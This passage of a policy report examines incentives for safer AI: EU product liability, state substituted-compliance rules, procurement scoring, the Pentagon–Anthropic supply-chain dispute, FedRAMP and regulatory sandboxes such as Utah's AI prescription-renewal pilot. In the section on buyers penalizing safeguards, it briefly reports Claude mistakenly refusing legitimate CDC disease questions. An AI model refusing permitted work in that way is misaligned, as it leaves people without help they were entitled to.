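The presumption of conformity and the code affect how regulators enforce the AI Act. Neither bars a claim for compensation, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon make it easier to sue over a defective AI product. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whereas American courts have not settled whether software counts as one.

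If Doyle lived in the EU and used a chatbot released after that date, she would have to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the developer was careless. Once she had presented a plausible case, the court could order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, perhaps including the internal email about untested drug advice. If the developer refused, the court would presume the chatbot was defective.

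The court would make the same presumption if the chatbot violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, but compliance would not create the opposite presumption. The court must consider the relevant safety requirements, so a developer could cite its compliance with a harmonized standard as evidence, though Doyle could still win. The directive does excuse a company whose product was defective because the law required it to be made that way, but a voluntary standard would not normally count as such a requirement. The previous directive let member states cap the total damages for injuries from the same defect, but this one does not.

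A business that lost money, or anyone else with a claim outside the directive, would rely on national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Accepting another regime's rules

A legislature can also reward compliance by sparing developers duplicate work. Under substituted compliance, a developer satisfies one law by meeting the requirements of another. The state laws now in force or about to take effect use this only to replace particular duties, whereas SB 3444 would have used it to grant immunity.

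California's 2025 law on safety frameworks, SB 53, lets developers follow a federal standard in place of state rules only for reporting serious safety incidents. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the section's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative if it is meant to address catastrophic risk and its reporting standards are about as strict as the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead.

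Suppose a federal agency publishes voluntary guidance asking developers to report incidents to it within 10 days, and California designates that guidance. A developer that chooses to follow it instead of California's reporting rule and reports on day 12 has violated California law, even though the guidance is not binding federally and California's own deadline was 15 days. The developer has less paperwork but is still subject to enforcement. California could lose information because the federal standard does not have to require a report to the state.

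New York's RAISE Act, the state's counterpart to SB 53, contains a similar option. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. In both states, a developer can use a federal standard only after officials approve it.

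Colorado's 2026 act treats insurers that are subject to the state's existing rules on algorithms as complying with the act in their insurance work. Lenders can use the notice that federal credit law already requires if it contains everything the Colorado act requires. These provisions avoid duplication, but they lower the standard if the other rules are less strict. California and New York let an agency judge whether other rules are strict enough, whereas Colorado's legislature decided this in advance for insurers.

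The table compares the main provisions as of December 2026.

| Measure | Who can use it | What they must do | What it affects | Status and use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas, AI governance act | Developers and deployers | Discover a violation by an approved route, or cure it within 60 days | Attorney general's penalties | In force; use unclear |
| Utah, HB 452 | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | File a safety policy and follow it | Professional licensing claims | In force; number of filings unclear |
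| Colorado, 2024 act | Developers and deployers | Take listed steps, or cure a violation and follow a risk framework | Attorney general's lawsuits | Repealed before anyone could use it |
| EU, harmonized standards | Mainly developers of high-risk systems | Meet a standard listed in the Official Journal | Proof of compliance with the AI Act | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
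| EU, code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models | Sign the code and keep its commitments | Supervision and size of fines | In use by most leading Western developers |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Follow a federal standard that the state has designated | Incident reporting | In force; requires a designation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Follow a federal standard that the state has approved | Incident reporting | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

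## Do governments favour safer developers when they buy AI or share computing power and data?

A government can also reward safety through what it buys, without limiting injured people's legal claims. But governments seldom pay extra for safer AI. Their purchasing rules mostly set a minimum that every supplier must meet, and programs that share computing power mostly choose users by size or research merit.

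### When safety changes who wins a contract

A buyer can make safety a minimum condition, which excludes bidders that fall short. It can instead award extra points for safety, so a less careful bidder can still compete but finds it harder to win. Or it can reserve some contracts for suppliers that meet a higher standard and leave the rest open.

Suppose a state agency wants a chatbot to answer questions about benefits. It gives each bid up to 60 points for performance and up to 40 for price. The lowest bid gets all 40 price points, and a bid twice as high gets 20. Halden, the company that tested its model for a day, bids $8 million. Merrow, a rival that spends more on testing, bids $10 million. Only Merrow has a safety certificate.

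| | Halden | Merrow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | 44 | 46 |
| Price | 40 | 32 |
| Total with no points for safety | 84 | 78 |
| Total with 5 points for a certificate | 84 | 83 |
| Total with 10 points for a certificate | 84 | 88 |

Merrow still loses with five safety points but wins with ten. To win without any, it would have to bid less than about $8.4 million, whereas with ten it could bid up to about $11.4 million. The ten points would therefore cover up to $3 million of extra spending on care, if Merrow could be sure of winning.

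If Halden then gets the same certificate, both companies receive the ten points and Halden wins by six again. A graded safety score would let Merrow keep more of its advantage.

If the certificate were a minimum condition, Merrow would win because Halden could not bid. This is a strong incentive to get certified, since a company without the certificate would lose the whole contract instead of a few points. But if Halden found a cheap way to qualify, Merrow's additional testing would give it no advantage in the bidding. A reserved market has the same weakness on a smaller scale, but it would let the agency require certified suppliers for chatbots that give medical advice, for example, without losing most of its choice of suppliers for chatbots that book appointments.

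### US federal contracts

US federal policy relies on minimum conditions. Vought (2025) told agencies to buy "effective and trustworthy" AI in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a White House budget office memo known as M-25-22. The memo has a "Buy American" provision, according to the OECD's summary, *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), and the National Law Review also describes a focus on AI developed and produced in the United States. The memo's clearest preference is therefore for American-made AI, but a buyer can infer little about a system's safety from where it was made.

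A companion memo, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI and sets minimum requirements for "high-impact" systems, which can seriously affect people's rights or safety. For example, an agency has to offer remedies or appeals to people affected by an AI-enabled decision. According to the National Law Review, agencies must stop or pause using high-impact AI that doesn't comply, and must publicly justify any waivers. These duties fall on agencies, but they give suppliers a reason to make compliance easy.

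A third memo, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It requires contracts for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, to include principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Suppliers must also provide some documentation about their models. These are again conditions of sale, and they concern political bias more than dangerous abilities.

The most detailed terms come from the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use. Its AI clause took effect on October 19, 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may test a supplier's LLM for safety, among other things, and suspend its use at any time. The supplier must report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's guardrails.

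That deadline is much shorter than the 30 days in the RISE Act, but a supplier whose model never had adequate safeguards would have no weakening to report. The government's own tests could catch inadequate safeguards, and the threat of suspension gives suppliers a reason to prepare for those tests. However, the government decides what to test, and the listed factors include bias and "unsolicited ideological content" as well as safety, so a safer model won't necessarily score better overall.

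The clause also limits what a contractor owes for decommissioning a system to 25% of the order if the government ends the order for cause. Halden would therefore owe at most $2 million on an $8 million order. The limit applies to all contractors, however careful they are.

The clause changes less for companies that only use AI internally. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that it applies when the government buys a product in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data. In those cases, the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, so a developer that relies on its terms to restrict dangerous uses has to check whether those restrictions still apply.

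GSA issued the clause as a deviation from its existing regulations, and formal rulemaking is still to come. The terms could change again. Later versions have already replaced GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an early draft that defined "American AI Systems".

### California and South Korea

California's Governor Newsom signed an executive order on March 30, 2026 that gave state agencies 120 days to recommend new certifications for AI vendors. Before a sale, vendors would attest to and explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The order did not include extra points in scoring for certified vendors.

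South Korea comes closer to favouring safer developers. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, covers "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. Public bodies that plan to use such AI must give priority consideration to products that have been assessed for their effects on people's fundamental rights. The act gives similar priority to products certified for safety and reliability.

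The Korean act doesn't fix how much weight "priority consideration" carries, so its value to suppliers depends on how officials write their tenders. Merrow would beat Halden if an agency treated certification as a ten-point bonus, but would lose by six points if the agency used it only to break ties. A certified supplier can at least argue that the agency must take its certificate into account, an argument that M-25-22 does not clearly give an American supplier.

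### Can a buyer penalize a developer's safeguards?

A large customer can also press a developer to remove limits that the developer considers necessary for safety. The Pentagon did this to Anthropic in 2026, and the dispute has led to two conflicting court decisions.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms. For example, they permitted offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means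 of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use." Anthropic would not give up its two remaining restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible. On February 24, Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

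Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. In early March, the Pentagon formally designated Claude a supply chain risk and ordered its removal within 180 days.

The Pentagon's main argument is about reliability. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes a memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who worried that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails. He also said that an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad made him doubt that the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) similarly defends the Pentagon's position,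 arguing that commanders can't be sure what they can rely on when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

This is a reasonable concern for a buyer, but a buyer who has it can choose another supplier. Anthropic's lawyer made this point in court, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The government could decline to buy Claude without attaching a damaging label to the company.

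### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled largely in Anthropic's favor. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and the case rested on whether the government could trust the company. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own supplier, but held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and that the company's designation under the first law was illegal. The evidence included an email Michael sent Anthropic the day after the Pentagon completed the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

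On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that this law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, even with good intentions. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI policy.

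Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, and did not think it covered a contractor that openly enforced limits on how customers could use its product. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The department had already planned to move its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense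 Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

For now, a large buyer can penalize a developer for limiting how its AI is used, and the penalty can far exceed the value of the lost contract. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the measures at issue in the California case would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million. Much of the difference depends on how far a ban restricts other companies' use of the developer's AI. During the California case, the government said that the designation at issue would not stop defense contractors from using Claude for non-Pentagon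 work, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Hegseth's original announcement had been much broader.

The dispute concerned what customers may do with a model, so it doesn't show that the government punishes companies for testing their models or publishing the results. But the appeals court's reasoning could extend to other safeguards. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a buyer could describe a refusal as a product failure. Some refusals are mistakes. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose staff have good reasons to ask about diseases, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A sensible purchasing rule would allow such fixes without treating every safeguard as a threat to supply.

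### What FedRAMP did for cloud security

The best American precedent for making safety a condition of sale is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which has vetted the security of cloud services since 2011. A service must implement security controls from a NIST catalog, about 400 of them at the strictest level, and an independent assessor usually checks the work. Claude gained authorization at the strictest level in June 2025, nine months before the Pentagon called it a supply chain risk. FedRAMP reviews security measures such as access controls and encryption. It does not judge what a model will say or what its developer lets customers do.

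Under a 2022 law, federal agencies must presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate, so a supplier can use one assessment to sell to many agencies. The presumption affects only purchasing and gives the supplier no defense if a customer sues.

FedRAMP clearly led companies to do the required work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, reported in 2019 that authorizations at 24 large agencies had risen from 390 to 926 in about two years. These counts include repeated use of the same service by different agencies, so they reflect adoption better than the number of suppliers that improved their security. Fifteen of the 24 agencies also told GAO that they did not always use the program as required, and one was using 90 cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorized.

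Evidence that the program reduced risk is much weaker. Almost half of the agencies said it had improved the security of their data, but this is the opinion of officials who were running the program. A better test would compare breaches at authorized services with breaches at similar services that never applied, although any difference could arise because more secure companies were more likely to apply.

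The costs are uncertain too. GAO reported in 2024 that estimates from agencies and suppliers ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because they tracked costs differently. A $1 million bill would hardly matter to Microsoft, but it would consume a fifth of the revenue of a startup with $5 million in sales. Startups have also struggled to find an agency willing to sponsor an application. Some avoid part of the burden by selling through a large cloud company that already has authorization, but they then depend on a company that may also be a competitor.

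FedRAMP began a faster process called 20x in 2025, with more automated checks and no need for a sponsor. That August it gave priority to AI chatbots that federal workers could use for everyday tasks. Priority rewards developers by bringing sales forward, at almost no cost to taxpayers. But FedRAMP gave it to products that agencies wanted quickly, without comparing their safety. A government could reward safety the same way by reviewing developers with strong independent test results first.

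### Public computing power and data

Governments could offer time on public computers in exchange for safety commitments, but the main programs have not done this.

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024, led by the National Science Foundation. It gives researchers and educators computing time, data and access to models, and companies contribute some of these resources. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of its first priority topics. A university team could therefore improve its chances by proposing to study safety, but the systems it built did not have to meet a safety standard.

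CalCompute is a proposed public computing cluster in California. SB 53, the state's law on safety frameworks, calls for a group of experts to plan it and report by January 1, 2027, if the legislature provides the money. The law describes safe and ethical AI as part of the cluster's purpose. It doesn't specify who would get access or on what terms, so the planners could propose a safety condition for access.

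By October 2025, the EU had selected 19 AI factories, which combine supercomputers with data and technical support. They favor startups and small businesses, which can get free computing time. The program aims to promote trustworthy AI, and its users must obey the AI Act like everyone else, but companies do not get more computing time for exceeding the act's requirements.

A safety condition on these programs would have little effect on the largest developers. JUPITER, a German supercomputer that hosts one of the AI factories, has about 24,000 advanced chips for all its users. By mid-2025, xAI had roughly 200,000 for its own use at its Memphis site. A company with that much computing power would not change its release policy to get a small share of a public machine.

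The condition would matter much more to companies and universities that cannot afford their own chips. In the earlier worked example, computing time worth $8 million would persuade the poorer developer to take more care, just as a contract with an $8 million profit would. The drawback is that small developers rarely train the models with the most dangerous abilities. They can still do harm by removing the safeguards from a powerful model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, are public. A grant could reasonably require them to keep those safeguards or replace them with equally good ones.

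A demanding safety condition might be counterproductive for universities, which use public computing power partly to find flaws in other people's models and develop better tests. Paperwork designed for a company releasing a product would slow this work down. Simple rules on handling dangerous results would make more sense.

Sharing data may give governments more influence over large companies than sharing computing power. A rich developer can buy more chips, but it cannot easily buy a national collection of health records. If a government offered controlled access to such records only to developers that passed independent security and safety tests, even the largest might want to qualify. The records would also belong, at least morally, to the patients, who would need protection whether or not the developer's models were safe.

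### Federal land and export licenses

Large developers also need land, electricity and permission to ship advanced chips abroad. US policy briefly tied all three to stronger safety or security conditions.

On January 14, 2025, President Biden ordered the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to find federal sites that companies could lease for AI data centers. The companies would pay for the construction, meet security requirements and help evaluate the national security risks of models developed at the sites. The order directly exchanged access to valuable federal land for safety work. It also applied to the right companies, because only developers of very large models needed data centers that large.

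President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, before any company had built a data center under it. His replacement order still makes federal land available, but projects qualify largely by size, for example by adding more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand. It drops the requirement to evaluate models, so a developer can now seek the same kind of land without making the safety commitment.

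Export benefits depend on security. The US requires a license to send advanced AI chips to many countries, and applying for one shipment at a time is slow. Since the fall of 2024, operators of foreign data centers have been able to apply for "validated end user" status, which lets them receive chips without a license for each shipment. Officials consider the site's physical security, cybersecurity and customers.

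In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a broader rule that would have given trusted operators larger allowances if they met strict security standards, including protection for model weights. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The 2024 program did not depend on this rule.

Better security can make AI safer, because someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards. But an operator with excellent locks and careful customer checks could qualify for chips even if a model running in its building gave patients dangerous advice about sedatives. A license condition could cover both problems only if officials also tested the models, which is much harder than inspecting a building.

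## What do regulatory sandboxes offer, and what have they shown?

A regulatory sandbox can be a large reward because it lets a company sell, under supervision, a product it could not otherwise legally sell. Sandboxes also usually leave injured people's right to sue intact, so those people lose less than they would under a safe harbor. There is good evidence that one sandbox helped companies raise money, but very little evidence on whether sandboxes make AI products safer.

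### From application to exit

The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) describes the usual stages of a sandbox. The government identifies a rule that blocks a new product and takes the power to relax it. Companies apply, and those it accepts agree to a scope and safeguards. They then test the product while a regulator monitors the trial and can pause or stop it. Finally, the government evaluates the evidence and decides whether to change the rule for everyone.

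Suppose Merrow, the hypothetical company that spends more than its rival on testing, wants its chatbot to adjust patients' sedative doses, a task the law reserves for doctors. In its sandbox application, Merrow names that rule and explains how it will prevent overdoses. The regulator might limit the trial to 200 patients for a year, exclude anyone with a history of seizures, and require monthly reports. When the year ends, Merrow must stop unless the regulator extends the trial or the legislature changes the law.

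Sandboxes offer at least one of three benefits, which people often confuse:

- A waiver means that the rule does not apply to Merrow during the trial.
- Protection from penalties means that the rule still applies, but the regulator will not punish Merrow for breaking it as long as Merrow follows the agreed plan or the regulator's guidance.
- Advice means only that the regulator explains the rule. It can still punish Merrow for a violation.

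An injured patient can normally sue in all three cases, but a waiver makes her case harder. If the regulator promised not to punish a violation, the patient can argue that Merrow still broke a safety law, which is usually negligent in itself. If the regulator waived the rule, Merrow did not break it, so she must prove carelessness some other way. Advice affects her case least, although Merrow could tell the jury that it followed the regulator's advice.

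### Sandboxes in Europe, Texas, Washington and London

Sandboxes under the EU's AI Act mainly offer protection from penalties. If a developer keeps to the plan it agreed with the national authority and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined for breaking the act. It remains liable for damage to other people. The act also relaxes some data rules so developers can reuse existing personal data to build certain systems in the public interest. A developer that completes a sandbox trial receives a report, which the authorities must consider favorably when they assess the product.

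Every EU member state was supposed to have a sandbox running by August 2, 2026. A year earlier, only Spain had one, and 16 countries had announced no plans, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), which cites the European Parliament's research service. The Digital Omnibus moved the deadline to August 2, 2027. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that the European Commission's AI Office may run an EU-level sandbox, with priority for smaller companies. The law firm CMS expected the EU-level sandbox to open in 2028.

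The new deadline falls only four months before the first duties for high-risk systems take effect. Until then, authorities cannot fine developers of those systems for breaking the duties, so protection from fines gives those developers little benefit.

The Texas act that gives companies a defense for finding their own violations also created a sandbox. The state's Department of Information Resources can let a company test a system for up to 36 months without a license or other authorization that state law would normally require. The company must report every quarter. During the test period, neither the attorney general nor a state agency can punish it for violating a rule the state has waived. The state cannot waive the act's own prohibitions, such as the ban on building a system to encourage suicide. The protection is from state enforcement, so an injured user could probably still sue. The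 program has been in force since January 1, 2026, and Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) lists Texas among the states with active sandboxes. It is unclear how many companies have joined.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let companies apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for waivers of federal rules, describing the foreseeable risks and their plans for reducing them. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules* reports that a waiver would last up to two years and be renewable for up to ten. Participants would have to report harm within 72 hours and could still face civil lawsuits. As of May 2026, the bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, according to Legisletter's *S. 2750*. It will lapse in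 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

The UK has an advisory sandbox and plans a stronger one. The government originally proposed two options for an AI Growth Lab, either one central lab or several run by individual regulators (RPC's *UK proposes AI Growth Lab*). In June 2026 it launched an Advisory AI Growth Lab, starting with legal services (Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK Launches Advisory AI Growth Lab With Legal Services Pilot*). This lab brings regulators together to explain existing rules but cannot relax them.

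Relaxing rules would require new legislation, the Regulating for Growth Bill. The bill would let ministers suspend or modify a law for a trial and ask Parliament to make the change permanent if the trial succeeded. HM Treasury promised in September that the powers would be ready to use in 2027 (*Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth*, 2026). The government's guidance promises "clear legal safeguards" but does not specify whether injured users would keep all their claims. In a March debate recorded in Hansard (2026), peers pressed a minister on whether the lab could relax safety duties.

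| Program | Main benefit | Can an injured user sue? | Latest status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU national sandboxes | No fines while following the plan and guidance | Yes | Due by August 2, 2027 |
| Utah's AI laboratory | No enforcement of specified rules | Yes | Running, with several health pilots |
| Texas's sandbox | Waiver of some state rules | Probably | In force; use unclear |
| SANDBOX Act | Waiver of federal rules | Yes | In committee in May 2026; lapses in January 2027 unless passed |
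| UK Advisory AI Growth Lab | Advice | Yes | Launched in June 2026 |
| UK sandbox powers | Waiver | Depends on the rules relaxed | Planned for 2027 |

### How Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates a separate contract, called a regulatory mitigation agreement, with each company it admits to its AI laboratory. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* describes two early agreements, one for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers and one for a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions. A later agreement, with the health company Doctronic, has drawn far more attention.

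Doctronic applied to renew prescriptions automatically. It argued that most of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors and that patients stop taking their medicine when renewals are slow. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lists 192 drugs, including ibuprofen and the blood thinner apixaban.

Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not enforce the ban on unlicensed practice, or certain telehealth rules, against Doctronic for these renewals. It will also not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Federal law still applies. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically let AI programs handle prescriptions,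 but that the Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it does not plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends on the agency not intervening, as well as on Utah's agreement.

A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks a prescription database for a newer prescription, then asks about side effects, other drugs, symptoms and recent tests. If everything fits the clinical guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it refers her to a doctor. It is not allowed to renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose, so Ann Doyle could not have used it to get her schedule for stopping a sedative.

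The agreement relaxes human review in three phases. Doctors check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Doctronic must send the state monthly reports on approvals, refusals and complaints, and report any harm it learns of.

The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason, so Doctronic has a strong incentive to be careful. It could lose the whole service after one bad report. A developer with a safe harbor usually risks losing its protection only after someone has been hurt and has sued.

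### What the first five months showed

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as a lab result, in the other 9%. The system referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals too cautious.

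At these rates, if nobody had checked the system's work, it would have renewed 720 of every 1,000 prescriptions, including about 65 for which a doctor would have wanted more information before renewing. Another 87 patients would have waited for a doctor unnecessarily.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a more favorable figure of 97% for cases in which either the first or a second doctor found the renewal appropriate. But the second doctor looked only at cases in which the first had hesitated, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer test would also have a second doctor check some of the renewals that the first approved.

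The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they relied on information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, they might have missed it too. The sample was also small. If the 250 patients in the first phase made one request each and the system recommended 180 renewals, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about one in 60, at the usual 95% confidence level, even if none of those renewals caused any. If no serious harm occurred through the second phase, with about 900 renewals in all, that limit would fall only to one in 300, which would be an alarming rate for routine renewals.

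All of these results come from the first phase, when a doctor still authorized every renewal. The state could have collected much of the same data without relaxing any rule, by having the AI advise doctors, who would make the decisions. The second phase is the more important test, because the system will act before a doctor has looked. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in that phase, but the signed agreement requires a review of every decision for 1,000 patients. If the state has accepted the smaller sample, it has given up some of its best evidence about the riskiest change.

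After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy updated its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The page lists no serious safety incidents, but it reports that outside testers found possible weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system. The office did not yet have "robust evidence on benefits."

### The medical board objects

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had made it, and called for the pilot's suspension in an April letter. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The American College of Physicians also objected to renewals without a doctor's review, because a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. An efficient refill system could miss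 such cases even if it approved only drugs that look appropriate on paper.

The state kept the pilot running but made changes. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it set up a working group with the board and considered requiring access to patients' existing health records. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the board, also lists an independent evaluation, the removal of one drug and clearer terms on liability.

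The agreement preserves every injured person's legal remedies, but liability still needed clarifying. A patient harmed by a bad prescription renewal would normally sue the doctor who signed it. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether the company behind an AI system has the same responsibility. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, which would help a patient who won her case but would not make it easier to prove.

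By October 2026, Utah also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems had joined the experiment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Doctronic's agreement was due to end that month unless the state extended it by up to a year. It is unclear whether the state did.

### Evidence from British finance

The best study of a sandbox is about financial technology. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened its sandbox in 2016 and admits companies in groups. The regulator can waive some of its own rules, promise in a letter not to take enforcement action, or give guidance. The letters do not limit what a company owes its customers.

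*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) estimates the sandbox's effect by comparing companies that entered at different times. After entering, companies raised about 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents. Because the regulator may have picked promising companies, those that entered later are a better comparison than those it never chose, since they also passed its selection. But a company may apply just as it is about to grow, and comparing entry times cannot fully rule that out.

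The study suggests that admission to a sandbox is valuable to companies, so a regulator can ask for real safety work in return. It does not measure whether customers lost money or received bad advice, and a company can attract investors and survive for years while selling a harmful product.

Cornelli and colleagues think part of the benefit comes from reducing investors' uncertainty about a company. Some investors and customers may treat admission to a sandbox as an official endorsement. Utah forbids participants to mention their agreements in advertising without permission. Cruz's bill would instead require participants to disclose that they are in a sandbox, which would warn users but might also make the company look better to them.

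Evaluations of AI sandboxes have been less ambitious. Spain's pilot admitted 12 high-risk systems, and the government used the experience to write practical guides to the AI Act. The AI Airlock, run by the UK's medicines regulator, began with five medical technologies and studied problems such as how to detect invented statements in AI-written reports. Regulators could learn from both programs what evidence to request, but each included too few products to show whether participation reduced injuries.

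### Learning, deregulation and favoritism

Supporters see this learning as the main reason for sandboxes. The Utah Department of Commerce argues that a 12-month trial gives the state data before it permanently changes the law. The Doctronic pilot has already raised practical questions about health records and liability that legislators might otherwise have overlooked. The pilot has also strained the state's expertise, and officials asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 further proposals. A regulator will learn little from a sandbox if it admits more companies than it can supervise.

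Critics of the SANDBOX Act think it would mostly remove rules. A public advocacy group quoted in Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* objects that a waiver would take effect automatically if an agency did not respond within 90 days, and that the White House could overrule an agency that refused. If an agency received 40 applications and had time to assess only 25 properly, it would have to reject the other 15 unread or let those waivers take effect. Utah's agreement, by contrast, took effect only after both the AI office and the licensing division had signed it.

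Cruz replies that a sandbox "is not a free pass," since companies must still obey other laws. That is true, but it does not answer the objection to automatic approval. The bill would also give Congress regular reports on how often agencies waived or modified rules, according to Akin's *Chair Cruz Introduces “Sandbox” Bill/AI Framework*. A count of waivers would be a poor guide to whether a rule was unnecessary, because Congress would need to know what happened to the people the rule had protected.

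Discretion also makes favoritism easier. The Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, warned that the bill would let the Trump administration "dole out favors to Big Tech companies" (*Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump*). The program does not exist yet, so this is a prediction, but companies would have a reason to seek such favors because a waiver is worth most when competitors lack one. In Utah, for example, a rival that copied Doctronic's service without an agreement could face charges of unlicensed practice. A state could reduce the problem by publishing its criteria and offering the same terms to every company that meets them.

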